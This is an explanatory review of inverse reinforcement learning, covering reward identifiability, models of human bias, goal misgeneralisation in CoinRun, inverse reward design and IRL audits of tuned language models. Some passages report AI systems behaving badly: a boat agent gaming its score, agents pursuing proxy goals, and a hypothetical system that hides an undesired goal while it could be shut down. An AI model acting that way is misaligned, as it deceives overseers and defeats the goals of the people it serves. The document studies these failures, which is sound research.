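A wrong β only rescales the recovered reward, so it does no harm unless something else fixes the scale. On the flower-bed grid, the scale was fixed because the observer knew that a delivery was worth 10. If the robot's β is 0.5 and the observer assumes 1, the estimated penalty for crossing is 2.86 instead of 4.

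A prior over rewards also partly fixes their scale, which may be why β matters in practice for Bayesian methods. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one such method on grid worlds with experts ranging from random to optimal. Slightly underestimating the expert's rationality did less harm than overestimating it. With few demonstrations, an underestimate gave better results than the true value.

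The looser standard lets the agent's mistakes follow any pattern as long as the best action stays the most common. Alice fails it because, at the corner, she nearly always does the thing that is worse for her. A systematic bias like hers can make a bad action the most common one. For soft-optimal experts who depart from the model, Villin and colleagues show that their transfer guarantees still hold, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

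Errors about the environment are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer is wrong about the dynamics by any amount, the recovered reward can be at a STARC distance of about 0.5 from the true one (the maximum is 1). The same is true of an error in the discount factor, provided that the agent's actions sometimes affect what happens next. These results apply to all three models of the agent and to nearly any replacement for them.

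The world with states A, B and a goal shows how a small error can do this. The agent's discount factor is 0.9, the observer thinks it is 0.89, and the agent goes straight to the goal. Suppose the observer recovers a reward of 11 for each step spent at A, 100 for leaving A and 1 for reaching the goal. This reward fits the agent's behaviour at 0.89, because staying at A forever is worth 100 and going to the goal is worth 100.89. At the agent's real discount factor, staying is worth 110 and leaving only 100.9, so an agent with the recovered reward would never leave A.

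As with transfer, the theorem shows that a bad reward can fit, and a method that favours small rewards may avoid it. But the discount factor is hard to check, and a hyperbolic discounter has no constant one. Skalse and Abate point out that engineers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily and that it is difficult to tell from a policy which value produced it.

Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can lead to a completely different reward. The proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which makes the result less alarming. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 chooses between two options. If it gets 0.01 for the first option and nothing for the second, it picks the first 50.25% of the time. If it loses 0.01 for the first option instead, it picks that option 49.75% of the time. The two rewards are opposites, but the behaviour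 is almost identical. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that agents with such small rewards are unlikely, and suggest setting a minimum size for the reward. Such an agent would also lose very little if somebody mistook its reward for the opposite one.

### A bias the observer knows about

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how well an observer infers an agent's reward when the observer's model of the agent's bias is right, wrong or roughly right. They created irrational agents by altering one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For example, replacing the true dynamics with more favorable ones makes the agent optimistic, and cutting off the sum of future rewards after a few steps makes it short-sighted. Because the agents were simulated, the researchers could compare each inferred reward with the true one, which nobody can do with real people.

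When the observer treated a biased agent as Boltzmann-rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often still much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality, and so was mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another.

A biased agent can reveal more about its reward than a rational one if the observer models the bias correctly. In small random worlds, every bias tested except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some setting that made the reward easier to infer. The same was true in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge between two others and its reward was one of four possibilities. The table shows how much an observer who knew the driver's planning horizon learned about the reward. A gain of 1.39 would mean complete certainty. The last column comes from a different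 method, which returns a single reward. A similarity of 1 means that this reward's weights are in the right proportions.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained | Similarity to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

The drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, so watching them taught the observer almost nothing about it. Short-sighted drivers who cared a great deal about speed left the road to overtake, while the others merged, so their behavior revealed more about their reward. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could even act short-sightedly on purpose when demonstrating a task to a robot. But the observer has to know the bias to learn from it this way, and real people have a mixture of biases, some of which psychologists may not have discovered.

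### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to learn a person's unknown biases along with their reward. They describe a person as a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer knows only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to work out both R and p.

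Any reward at all fits, because there is always a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. These are some of the pairs that produce Alice's trips:

| Planner | Reward | Alice, on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting | 10 for the café, 6 for a doughnut | Wants the café but gives in to temptation |
| Fully rational | 1 for doing what she does, 0 for anything else | Never makes a mistake |
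| Fully anti-rational | −1 for doing what she does, 0 for anything else | Always does what is worst for her |
| Returns her behaviour for any reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Hyperbolic discounting after reversing the reward's sign | −10 for the café, −6 for a doughnut | Hates both, and plans as if she loved them |

Observing an agent in several environments doesn't resolve this ambiguity, though it resolved much of the earlier one. An unrestricted planner can respond to each new environment in any way. Even if the planner must work the same way in every environment, the last pair in the table will still match the first in all of them, because its two minus signs cancel.

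A machine that acts on the wrong pair can lose a lot of reward. Suppose it follows some policy without knowing whether a person's reward is R or −R. Its loss if the reward is R and its loss if the reward is −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for R. It therefore loses at least half of that gap in one of the two cases, and it can't tell from the person's behaviour which case is real.

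### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair

The usual way to choose among explanations that all fit is to take the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and argue as follows:

1. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy. A program for any pair that fits is therefore almost a program for the policy, and can't be much shorter than the shortest one.
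2. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent pairs each need only the policy and a little extra code, such as "give 1 for doing what the policy does".
3. Those three pairs are therefore about as short as any pair can be.
4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes very little code, so the opposite of the true reward is about as simple as the true one.
5. A sensible pair has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes, and how bad they are. The policy doesn't contain this information, so the sensible pair is longer than the three in step 2.

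The first four steps are proven if these operations are short in the chosen programming language. The condition is needed because someone could invent a language in which the right pair is a single character. The fifth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements about mistakes are complicated and variable. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a sensible pair would have to include the size of each effect. People also disagree about which choices are rational in some well-known puzzles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

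The conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the conjecture. If the sensible pair were the shortest, the others would still be only slightly longer, and the gap wouldn't grow as the observer collected more behaviour. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a short goal is evidence of an agent, because that comparison held the planner fixed. If the planner can vary, we can build the rational pair by using the sensible pair to compute the policy and then rewarding the person for following it.

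### Assuming that people are roughly sensible

Nobody seriously thinks that Alice is anti-rational, so the obvious reply is to rule such planners out, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree. Doing so requires what they call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what counts as rational or worth wanting that don't follow from observations. One very modest assumption, that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, removes the pairs in which Alice works against herself. Another, that the reward depends on what she eats and not on her doing what she does, removes the pair in which she is fully rational. But even with both assumptions, we can't tell whether the doughnut is a temptation or a preference.

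Shah and colleagues tested how well rewards can be recovered under two modest assumptions. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. The demonstrators were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or hyperbolic discounters like Alice or like Beth, each with and without Boltzmann noise. A neural network served as the planner. One version learned the demonstrator's biases from tasks with known rewards, and another started as a nearly optimal planner and then adjusted to the demonstrator's behaviour. The table gives the true reward earned by planning with the recovered reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column shows how often each method predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions after the walls moved.

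| Planner | Average, all 12 | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann demonstrator | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 | 61.3% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 59.8% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 62.0% |
| Network that starts nearly optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 63.6% |
| Network that starts from nothing | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4% |
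| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 | 25.7% |

Both assumptions helped, and learning the biases beat assuming the wrong ones on average. Without either assumption, the recovered reward was nearly worthless, which is consistent with the impossibility result. Shah and colleagues are nevertheless unenthusiastic about the approach, because a network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm. The exact planner did better than every network on all the demonstrators without noise, even the biased ones, whose biases it had wrong. However, the task was forgiving, because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals its location, which is enough information to score well.

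The table's last column is the most worrying. For the optimal demonstrator, the network that started from scratch recovered the worst reward but predicted actions best, while the exact planner recovered the best reward but predicted them worst. An analyst who chose a method by its predictions, as is normal in machine learning, would have ended up with the worst reward. Steinhardt and Evans had warned of this in a 2017 post on misspecified models. They argued that machine learning is good at predicting what people can observe, but that good predictions don't show that a model has correctly inferred what nobody observes, such as preferences.

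In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano imagines that the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Asking the person doesn't help, since their answers are already in the table. Even then, Christiano thinks the problem is wide open. A perfectly accurate model of the person would let a machine imitate them, but to do better than the person, the machine needs to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. That makes the model of mistakes the most important part of the method, and predictive accuracy doesn't help in choosing it.

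### What psychology can add

People infer each other's goals all the time, even from mistaken actions. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people trips like Alice's and Beth's, after earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. The explanations people rated highest were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues infer goals even from plans that fail, by modelling an agent that plans a little way ahead, acts and then plans again. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers the biases themselves.

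Two papers from 2026 use psychology more sparingly. *Robots That Know What to Ask* notes that a demonstrator may attend to some features of a task and neglect others. The robot asks for more demonstrations that concentrate on the neglected features, and treats the person as more rational about the features they attended to. This assumes only that people choose better when they are paying attention. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* deals with the human judgements that developers use to train language models. It varies the assumed β from response to response, so that judgements that a bias has probably distorted count for less. Earlier methods lowered β for a whole situation, which also discounted the judgements of people who had avoided the bias.

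Psychology can therefore rule out the absurd pairs and make many ordinary inferences more accurate. It helps less where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An experiment could measure the craving and the regret precisely, but treating the regret as the person's real preference would still be a normative assumption. Christiano expects simple models of error to be good enough in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they will be enough for designing a city or running a company.

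## How does the recovered reward differ from the reward the designer intended?

When the observed agent is a trained machine, a recovered reward can describe the machine perfectly and still differ from what its designer intended. Four things are easy to confuse. The intended reward would express what the designer wants. The specified reward is the signal the designer wrote down and used in training. The internal objective is whatever the trained system represents and uses to choose its actions, if it has such a thing. The behavioural objective is what the system appears to pursue.

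Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define the behavioural objective in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* as the objective that perfect IRL would recover. They credit the idea to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which uses the term *reward-result gap* for the difference between this objective and the reward used in training. They add that every system arguably has a behavioural objective, even a brick or a bottle cap. The bottle cap's objective is uninformative because it only rewards behaving like a bottle cap.

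Defining a system's goal as the reward IRL recovers doesn't identify a single goal, because even perfect IRL returns a set of rewards. The set also depends on the settings in which the observer watched the system. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) accounts for this dependence by allowing a system to have one goal in training and another in a new setting.

### A boat that didn't finish the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example of a gap between the specified and the intended reward, in which an agent was trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent instead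 found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It scored 20% more on average than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that wasn't potential-based. Potential-based shaping would have cancelled out over each lap of the lagoon, as it did for Klassen's bicycle, but these points gave the agent a net reward on every lap.

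Suppose an analyst ran IRL on recordings of this boat, with features for targets hit, crashes and finishing the race. The recovered reward would favour hitting targets and put little or no weight on finishing. It would correctly describe what the boat was pursuing, but it wouldn't indicate that anyone had wanted the boat to win a race. More recordings or a better behavioural model wouldn't reveal this either, because what the designers wanted didn't affect the boat's choices.

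OpenAI suggests learning from human demonstrations as one remedy, since most people would try to complete the course. IRL on human players would probably recover a reward closer to the intended one, but it could still go wrong. A boat hits targets as it goes round the course, so the same laps fit both a wish to finish and a wish to score. Passing up the lagoon would indicate a wish to finish, but only if the player knew they could score more there.

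### A coin at the end of every level

A trained agent can also pursue the wrong goal even when the specified reward is what the designer intended. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* lists some causes, such as rewards that are too rare, stalled training and too little exploration. Another cause is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent does well in training, keeps its skills in a new setting and uses them to pursue a different goal.

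Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps. When Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places, the agent still competently reached the right-hand end but generally ignored the coin.

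In the training levels, a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and a reward of 10 for reaching the end of the level are always equal, so no IRL method could distinguish them by observing an agent there, and neither could the training process. Langosco and colleagues note the parallel with what Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability, where the behaviour seen so far fits two rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The analyst's prior or penalty breaks such ties in IRL, while in training they are broken by the tendencies of the network and the learning algorithm, which here favoured moving right.

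An agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent trained in the same way and tested on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The small difference probably comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a neater check, in which making the coin invisible hardly changed a trained agent's score.

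Langosco and colleagues found similar results in three other games:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top-right corner |
| Maze with a line | The goal is a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests, with a reward only for opening chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

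If IRL were run on the CoinRun agent in the test levels, with one feature for reaching the coin and another for moving right, it would presumably put nearly all the weight on moving right. Langosco and colleagues didn't run IRL on that agent. The closest they came was applying Orseau and colleagues' test for agents and devices to paths on a grid. The test gave a probability above 99.9% that paths straight to the goal's former location came from an agent, and about 7% for paths that wandered at random unless they met a memorised route. The same calculation gives a probability for each possible goal, so it is a small case of Bayesian IRL, but the researchers had scripted the paths themselves.

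Training on more varied levels can separate the two goals, just as observing an agent in a second environment can. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation, and kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area around it.

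A few unusual levels may not be enough if the agent is trained only to do well on average. If the coin is out of place in one level in 1,000, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most a thousandth of the available reward, and training may never correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead minimises the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible result on any level, so rare levels count in full. The paper shows that goal misgeneralisation can survive approximate training on average reward but not training on this objective. In its grid-world tests, existing methods based on this objective were more robust than ordinary training, although they didn't always find the policy that the theory calls for.

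Telling the two goals apart still requires levels where they lead to different behavior, and nobody can vary everything. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a hypothetical assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the Covid pandemic. The goals "book a restaurant" and "book whatever she prefers" led to the same bookings until she wanted to meet her friends by video call.

### The same behaviour from different insides

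Systems that behave the same way can also compute different things. For example, three delivery robots might all go round the flower bed. One repeats a stored list of moves. Another searches the possible routes for the one with the highest return under the specified reward. The third also searches, but uses a shaped version of that reward, which gives −10 for reaching the door and offsets this with extra reward along the way.

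Hubinger and colleagues reserve *optimiser* for systems that search through options using an objective represented inside them. By that definition, the robot with the list isn't an optimiser and has no internal objective. IRL on the detour returns the same set of rewards for all three robots. Parking a van in the way distinguishes the robot with the list, because it drives into the van. Changing the dynamics can't distinguish the robot with the shaped reward, because the shaping leaves its best actions the same, so someone has to look inside that robot to find out which reward it uses.

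That difference is harmless, but *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a harmful one between two systems. One performs its task as the designers intended. The other has an undesired goal and knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly, so it behaves well while that threat lasts. The two are indistinguishable in training, so IRL on the training record would infer the same reward for both. The result is misleading because the observer's model leaves out the second system's beliefs about being shut down.

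An agent's internal estimates of reward can also mislead an observer about its goal. The CoinRun agent learned by proximal policy optimisation, which trains an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic might therefore have concluded that the goal was to be at the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and every time went through and kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

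The critic guides training but doesn't choose actions, so it isn't an internal objective in the sense used by Hubinger and colleagues. Langosco and colleagues don't address whether the actor has one. Making the wall permeable does improve the description of the agent's behaviour, since "go to the wall" and "move right" had fitted equally well until then.

### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

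Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning generally doesn't give an agent the specified reward as its internal objective. During training, a reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is probably processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens whatever led it to pick the rubbish up. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, its training has given it no reason to do so.

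Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. One argument for expecting such agents is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that the proofs assume the agent tries every action, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. Another argument is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. But it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, as CoinRun illustrates. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people care more about other things.

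This argument has limits. An agent that understands how people assign its rewards could earn more by pursuing reward instead of the task when the two conflict, so training might favour it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions a reply by the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. In 2023, Turner added a note to his essay saying that it is about policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, such as proximal policy optimisation. The essay also leaves open how the argument applies to language models, which can read about rewards long before their reinforcement learning begins.

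The specified reward isn't necessarily the true reward behind a trained agent's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues point out that after training, the agent's actions no longer depend directly on the specified reward. This complicates any test of IRL that uses a trained agent and treats the specified reward as the correct answer. If the recovered reward is different, the method may have failed, or the agent may have learned something else.

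Designers may deliberately specify a reward that differs from the intended one. They add shaping to speed up learning, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests that a reward might have to steer an agent away from unsafe states to make up for the agent's weaknesses. Anyone who reads such a reward as a statement of the designer's values will misunderstand it.

### Reading the specified reward as evidence

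A specified reward is still evidence of what the designer wanted, because the designer presumably chose one that worked in the situations they had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that uses this assumption to infer the intended reward.

In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer expects only grass and dirt paths, so the reward contains no penalty for lava. If lava lies on the shortest route, a robot that takes its reward literally will drive into it.

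The method assumes that designers are more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the reward they really intend. Let w be the intended weights on the features and w̃ the specified ones. Let φ̃(w̃) be the average feature totals that a robot with the specified weights collects in the training environment. The probability that the designer writes w̃ is then

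$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\varphi(\tilde w)\big)}{\sum_{w'} \exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\varphi(w')\big)}$$

The sum (an integral in the paper) runs over all the rewards that the designer could have written, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing one. Bayes' theorem turns this into a posterior over what the designer intended:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w)\, P(w)$$

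The training environment has no lava, so the feature total for lava is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The intended weight on lava therefore multiplies zero in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it doesn't affect the likelihood. If the prior on the lava weight is uniform from −10 to 10 and independent of the other weights, the posterior on it is also uniform over that range, even though the specified weight is 0. The weight on grass does affect the likelihood, because the designer could have written a reward that sent the robot across the grass and chose not to.

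This uncertainty doesn't protect the robot on its own. The average lava weight is still 0, so a robot that maximised its expected reward would drive into the lava like the literal one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot cautious instead. It draws a sample of weights from the posterior and picks the path ξ that does best under the least favourable of them:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \min_{w} \; w \cdot \varphi(\xi)$$

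If crossing one square of lava saves four steps with a reward of -1 each, the shortcut's total reward is nearly 6 lower than the detour's in the worst case, so the robot takes the detour. Two details made a large difference in practice. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole path. Rewards also have no natural zero, so the robot needs a baseline to compare each path with, and the average features from the training environment worked best.

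The denominator takes a lot of computation, because every reward the designer might have written requires solving a new planning problem. A faster approximation is to run the robot in the training environment with the specified reward, treat the resulting behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and apply maximum entropy IRL. The specified reward then affects the result only through the behaviour it produces in that environment. Running IRL on an agent can therefore provide evidence about its designer's intentions, if the agent is in an environment where the designer was happy with its behaviour.

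Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps that had no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. When the robots had a feature for each type of ground, the cautious robot avoided lava that the literal robot crossed. In another version, two sensors always agreed in training, but in the test one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot entered lava squares less often and preferred targets on which both sensors agreed.

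The harder versions had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square. Inverse reward design worked about as well as before if the simulated designer had fitted the reward directly to the measurements. If the designer had first trained a classifier to sort the ground into dirt, grass and target, every method did much worse. The classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one square of lava for the target, so the literal robot did worse. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which aren't a weighted sum of the raw measurements.

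In the boat example, points and finishing would correspond to the two sensors. If they had been correlated on the courses OpenAI had in mind, inverse reward design would treat "score points" and "finish the race" as equally good interpretations of the score. A cautious boat would then try to do both. But it would need a feature for finishing, and someone would have to specify which courses OpenAI had in mind.

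A robot that avoids anything unfamiliar would avoid even something valuable, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will have to ask the designer further questions. Armstrong and colleagues tried this on CoinRun with a proprietary algorithm from the company where some of them work. The algorithm compared the training levels with images from 50 new levels, without any reward information for the new levels, and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of test levels. When a person chose the right candidate from a pair of pictures, the figure rose to 71.70%. Averaging helps in CoinRun because an agent can pursue both candidates to some extent. It fails in the lava example because the positive and negative weights cancel out.

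### Demonstrations that teach

A person can also make their own goals easier to infer. Ordinary IRL assumes that a demonstrator acts as they would if nobody were watching. Cooperative IRL, a game by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, drops this assumption. In the game, a person and a robot are both scored by the person's reward. Because the robot's later actions count towards the person's score, the person may do better by giving up some reward now to teach the robot about their goals.

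Suppose an apple is worth 0.55 to someone and a pear 0.45. They pick two pieces of fruit while a robot watches, and the robot then picks ten apples, ten pears or six of each. The robot knows only that the two values add up to 1, and it treats every possible split as equally likely.

| The person picks | Worth | The robot then picks | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two apples | 1.10 | Ten apples | 5.50 | 6.60 |
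| One of each | 1.00 | Six of each | 6.00 | 7.00 |

Someone who ignored the robot would take two apples. The robot would infer only that an apple is worth more than 0.5, so its best estimate would be 0.75 and it would pick ten apples. By taking one of each instead, the person loses 0.10 but gains 0.50 because the robot then chooses better.

The observer's model of the person's behaviour has to allow for teaching. If the person picks one apple and one pear, an ordinary method that assumes optimality would infer that they value the two equally. In this game, anyone who values an apple at between about 0.42 and 0.58 does best to pick one of each, and a robot that knows this will infer that range instead of equal values. Teaching also partly overcomes the objection that acting on a preference is an inefficient way to convey it, since the person can choose the most informative action.

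### Choosing whose behaviour to use

IRL on a human demonstrator estimates that person's aims. The estimate is a good guide to the intended reward if the demonstrator wants the machine to do what the designer wants, and if the behavioural model allows for human bias. A taxi driver's routes, for example, may reflect the driver's preferences more than the passengers'. IRL on a trained agent estimates what the agent pursues, so it can be used to audit the agent. Researchers have begun to audit language models this way.

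An example from *Goal Misgeneralization* shows how the recovered reward can differ from the intended one. A traveller's true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. The traveller twice picks a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop. A booking assistant looks for weights that predict these choices and happens to find 1, −5 and 2, which predict both correctly because the penalty for stops outweighs the other terms. When the assistant later chooses between non-stop flights, it books an expensive one at night.

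If an auditor ran IRL on the assistant's bookings, the result could correctly show that the assistant prefers expensive night flights. But the bookings don't show that the traveller dislikes them, so the auditor needs separate evidence of what the traveller wants before calling this a fault. The auditor also needs bookings from days when several non-stop flights were available, because on the two original occasions the assistant would have booked the same flights as the traveller, and the auditor would have found nothing wrong.

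## What has been found when the method is applied to trained AI systems?

Researchers who test IRL on trained AI systems often use language models they tuned themselves, because they know the training reward. They judge the recovered reward in three ways. *Fit* is how well the reward predicts the tuned model's outputs or sorts texts into labelled groups. *Agreement* is how closely its scores match those of the known reward. *Retraining* means tuning the starting model again with the recovered reward and comparing the result with the original tuned model. A reward can do well on one measure and badly on another.

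### What a language model's reward describes

A language model gives a probability π(y | x) to each response y to a prompt x. Developers who tune a model by reinforcement learning usually reward good responses and charge the model for moving away from its starting version, π₀. The tuned model then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[ R(x,y) - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \Big]$$

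If π₀ gave every response the same probability, the charge would amount to the entropy bonus of a soft-optimal agent. The best policy is again a softmax, but one that starts from π₀:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(R(x,y)/\alpha\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,y) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \alpha \log Z(x)$$

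The reward is a scaled log-ratio of the two models' probabilities plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The behaviour doesn't determine that term, since any other function of the prompt would fit equally well.

Suppose α is 1 and the training reward is 2 for a polite reply and 0 for a rude one. On one prompt, the starting model is polite half the time, and tuning raises this to 88%. On another, it is already polite 95% of the time, and tuning raises this to 99.3%. The log-ratio for the polite reply is 0.57 on the first prompt and 0.04 on the second, although the reward is 2 both times. The difference between the polite and rude log-ratios is 2 on each prompt, which matches the difference in training reward. An auditor can therefore compare the log-ratios of two responses to the same prompt, but not those of responses to different prompts.

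The log-ratio also measures only the change that tuning made. If the starting model flatters its users and tuning doesn't change that habit, the log-ratio is no higher for flattering answers, however often the tuned model gives them.

Any two models have a log-ratio, even if neither was tuned from the other. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked which reward would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, a model from a different company. That reward showed the same split between agency and communion (roughly, achievement and relationships) as reward models built on Gemma and Llama. This is a useful way to compare two models, but the recovered reward did not produce the difference between them, because nobody used it to train Llama from Gemma.

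An auditor who has both models' probabilities can compute the log-ratio directly. But the log-ratio only restates the behaviour, as the trivial reward does, and many companies release a model's text but not its probabilities. Researchers therefore usually collect responses from both models and train a separate reward function to score the tuned model's responses higher.

### A reward for avoiding toxic text

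In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tuned two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. A toxicity classifier supplied the training reward. Their recovered reward was a weighted sum of the numbers the language model uses internally to represent a text. They chose the weights so that non-toxic texts scored higher than toxic ones by a margin.

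On 500 held-out sentences, the recovered rewards classified 84.2% correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. These figures measure agreement with toxicity labels. The known reward did slightly worse on this measure, and a recovered reward that scores higher must differ from it somewhere. The training pairs contrasted non-toxic texts with toxic ones, so the method was unlikely to find any other goal that tuning had instilled.

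Joselowitz and colleagues then retrained the models. The table gives the share of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of prompts for this purpose:

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on the known reward | Tuned on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The recovered reward passed a fair test on the smaller model. The larger model is a weak test because training on the known reward had hardly changed it, so even a reward with no effect would have come within two percentage points of the known reward's result.

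The method also returned many different rewards. Joselowitz and colleagues saved one after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of those for the smaller model sorted the texts about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. All eight came from the same fitting run and were saved at different points, so the range reflects the ambiguity of the method. The researchers call the range a strength because they think it reflects the variety of human preferences, but that seems wrong.

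*Learning from Failures* (2025) also measured agreement. Patel, Bou and colleagues detoxified several small models with a known classifier reward. For each model, they collected 20,000 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair from before tuning and one from after. Their *failure-aware* method gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or barely separates. It identifies these pairs either from the reward's margins or with the help of toxicity labels.

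These are the results for the Pythia model with 410 million parameters. F1 measures how well a reward separates toxic from non-toxic text, and the best score is 1. The last column gives the STARC distance without the final halving, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

| Method | F1 | Distance from the known reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures from labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
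| Maximum entropy, failures from labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures from margins | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from margins | 0.802 | 0.822 |

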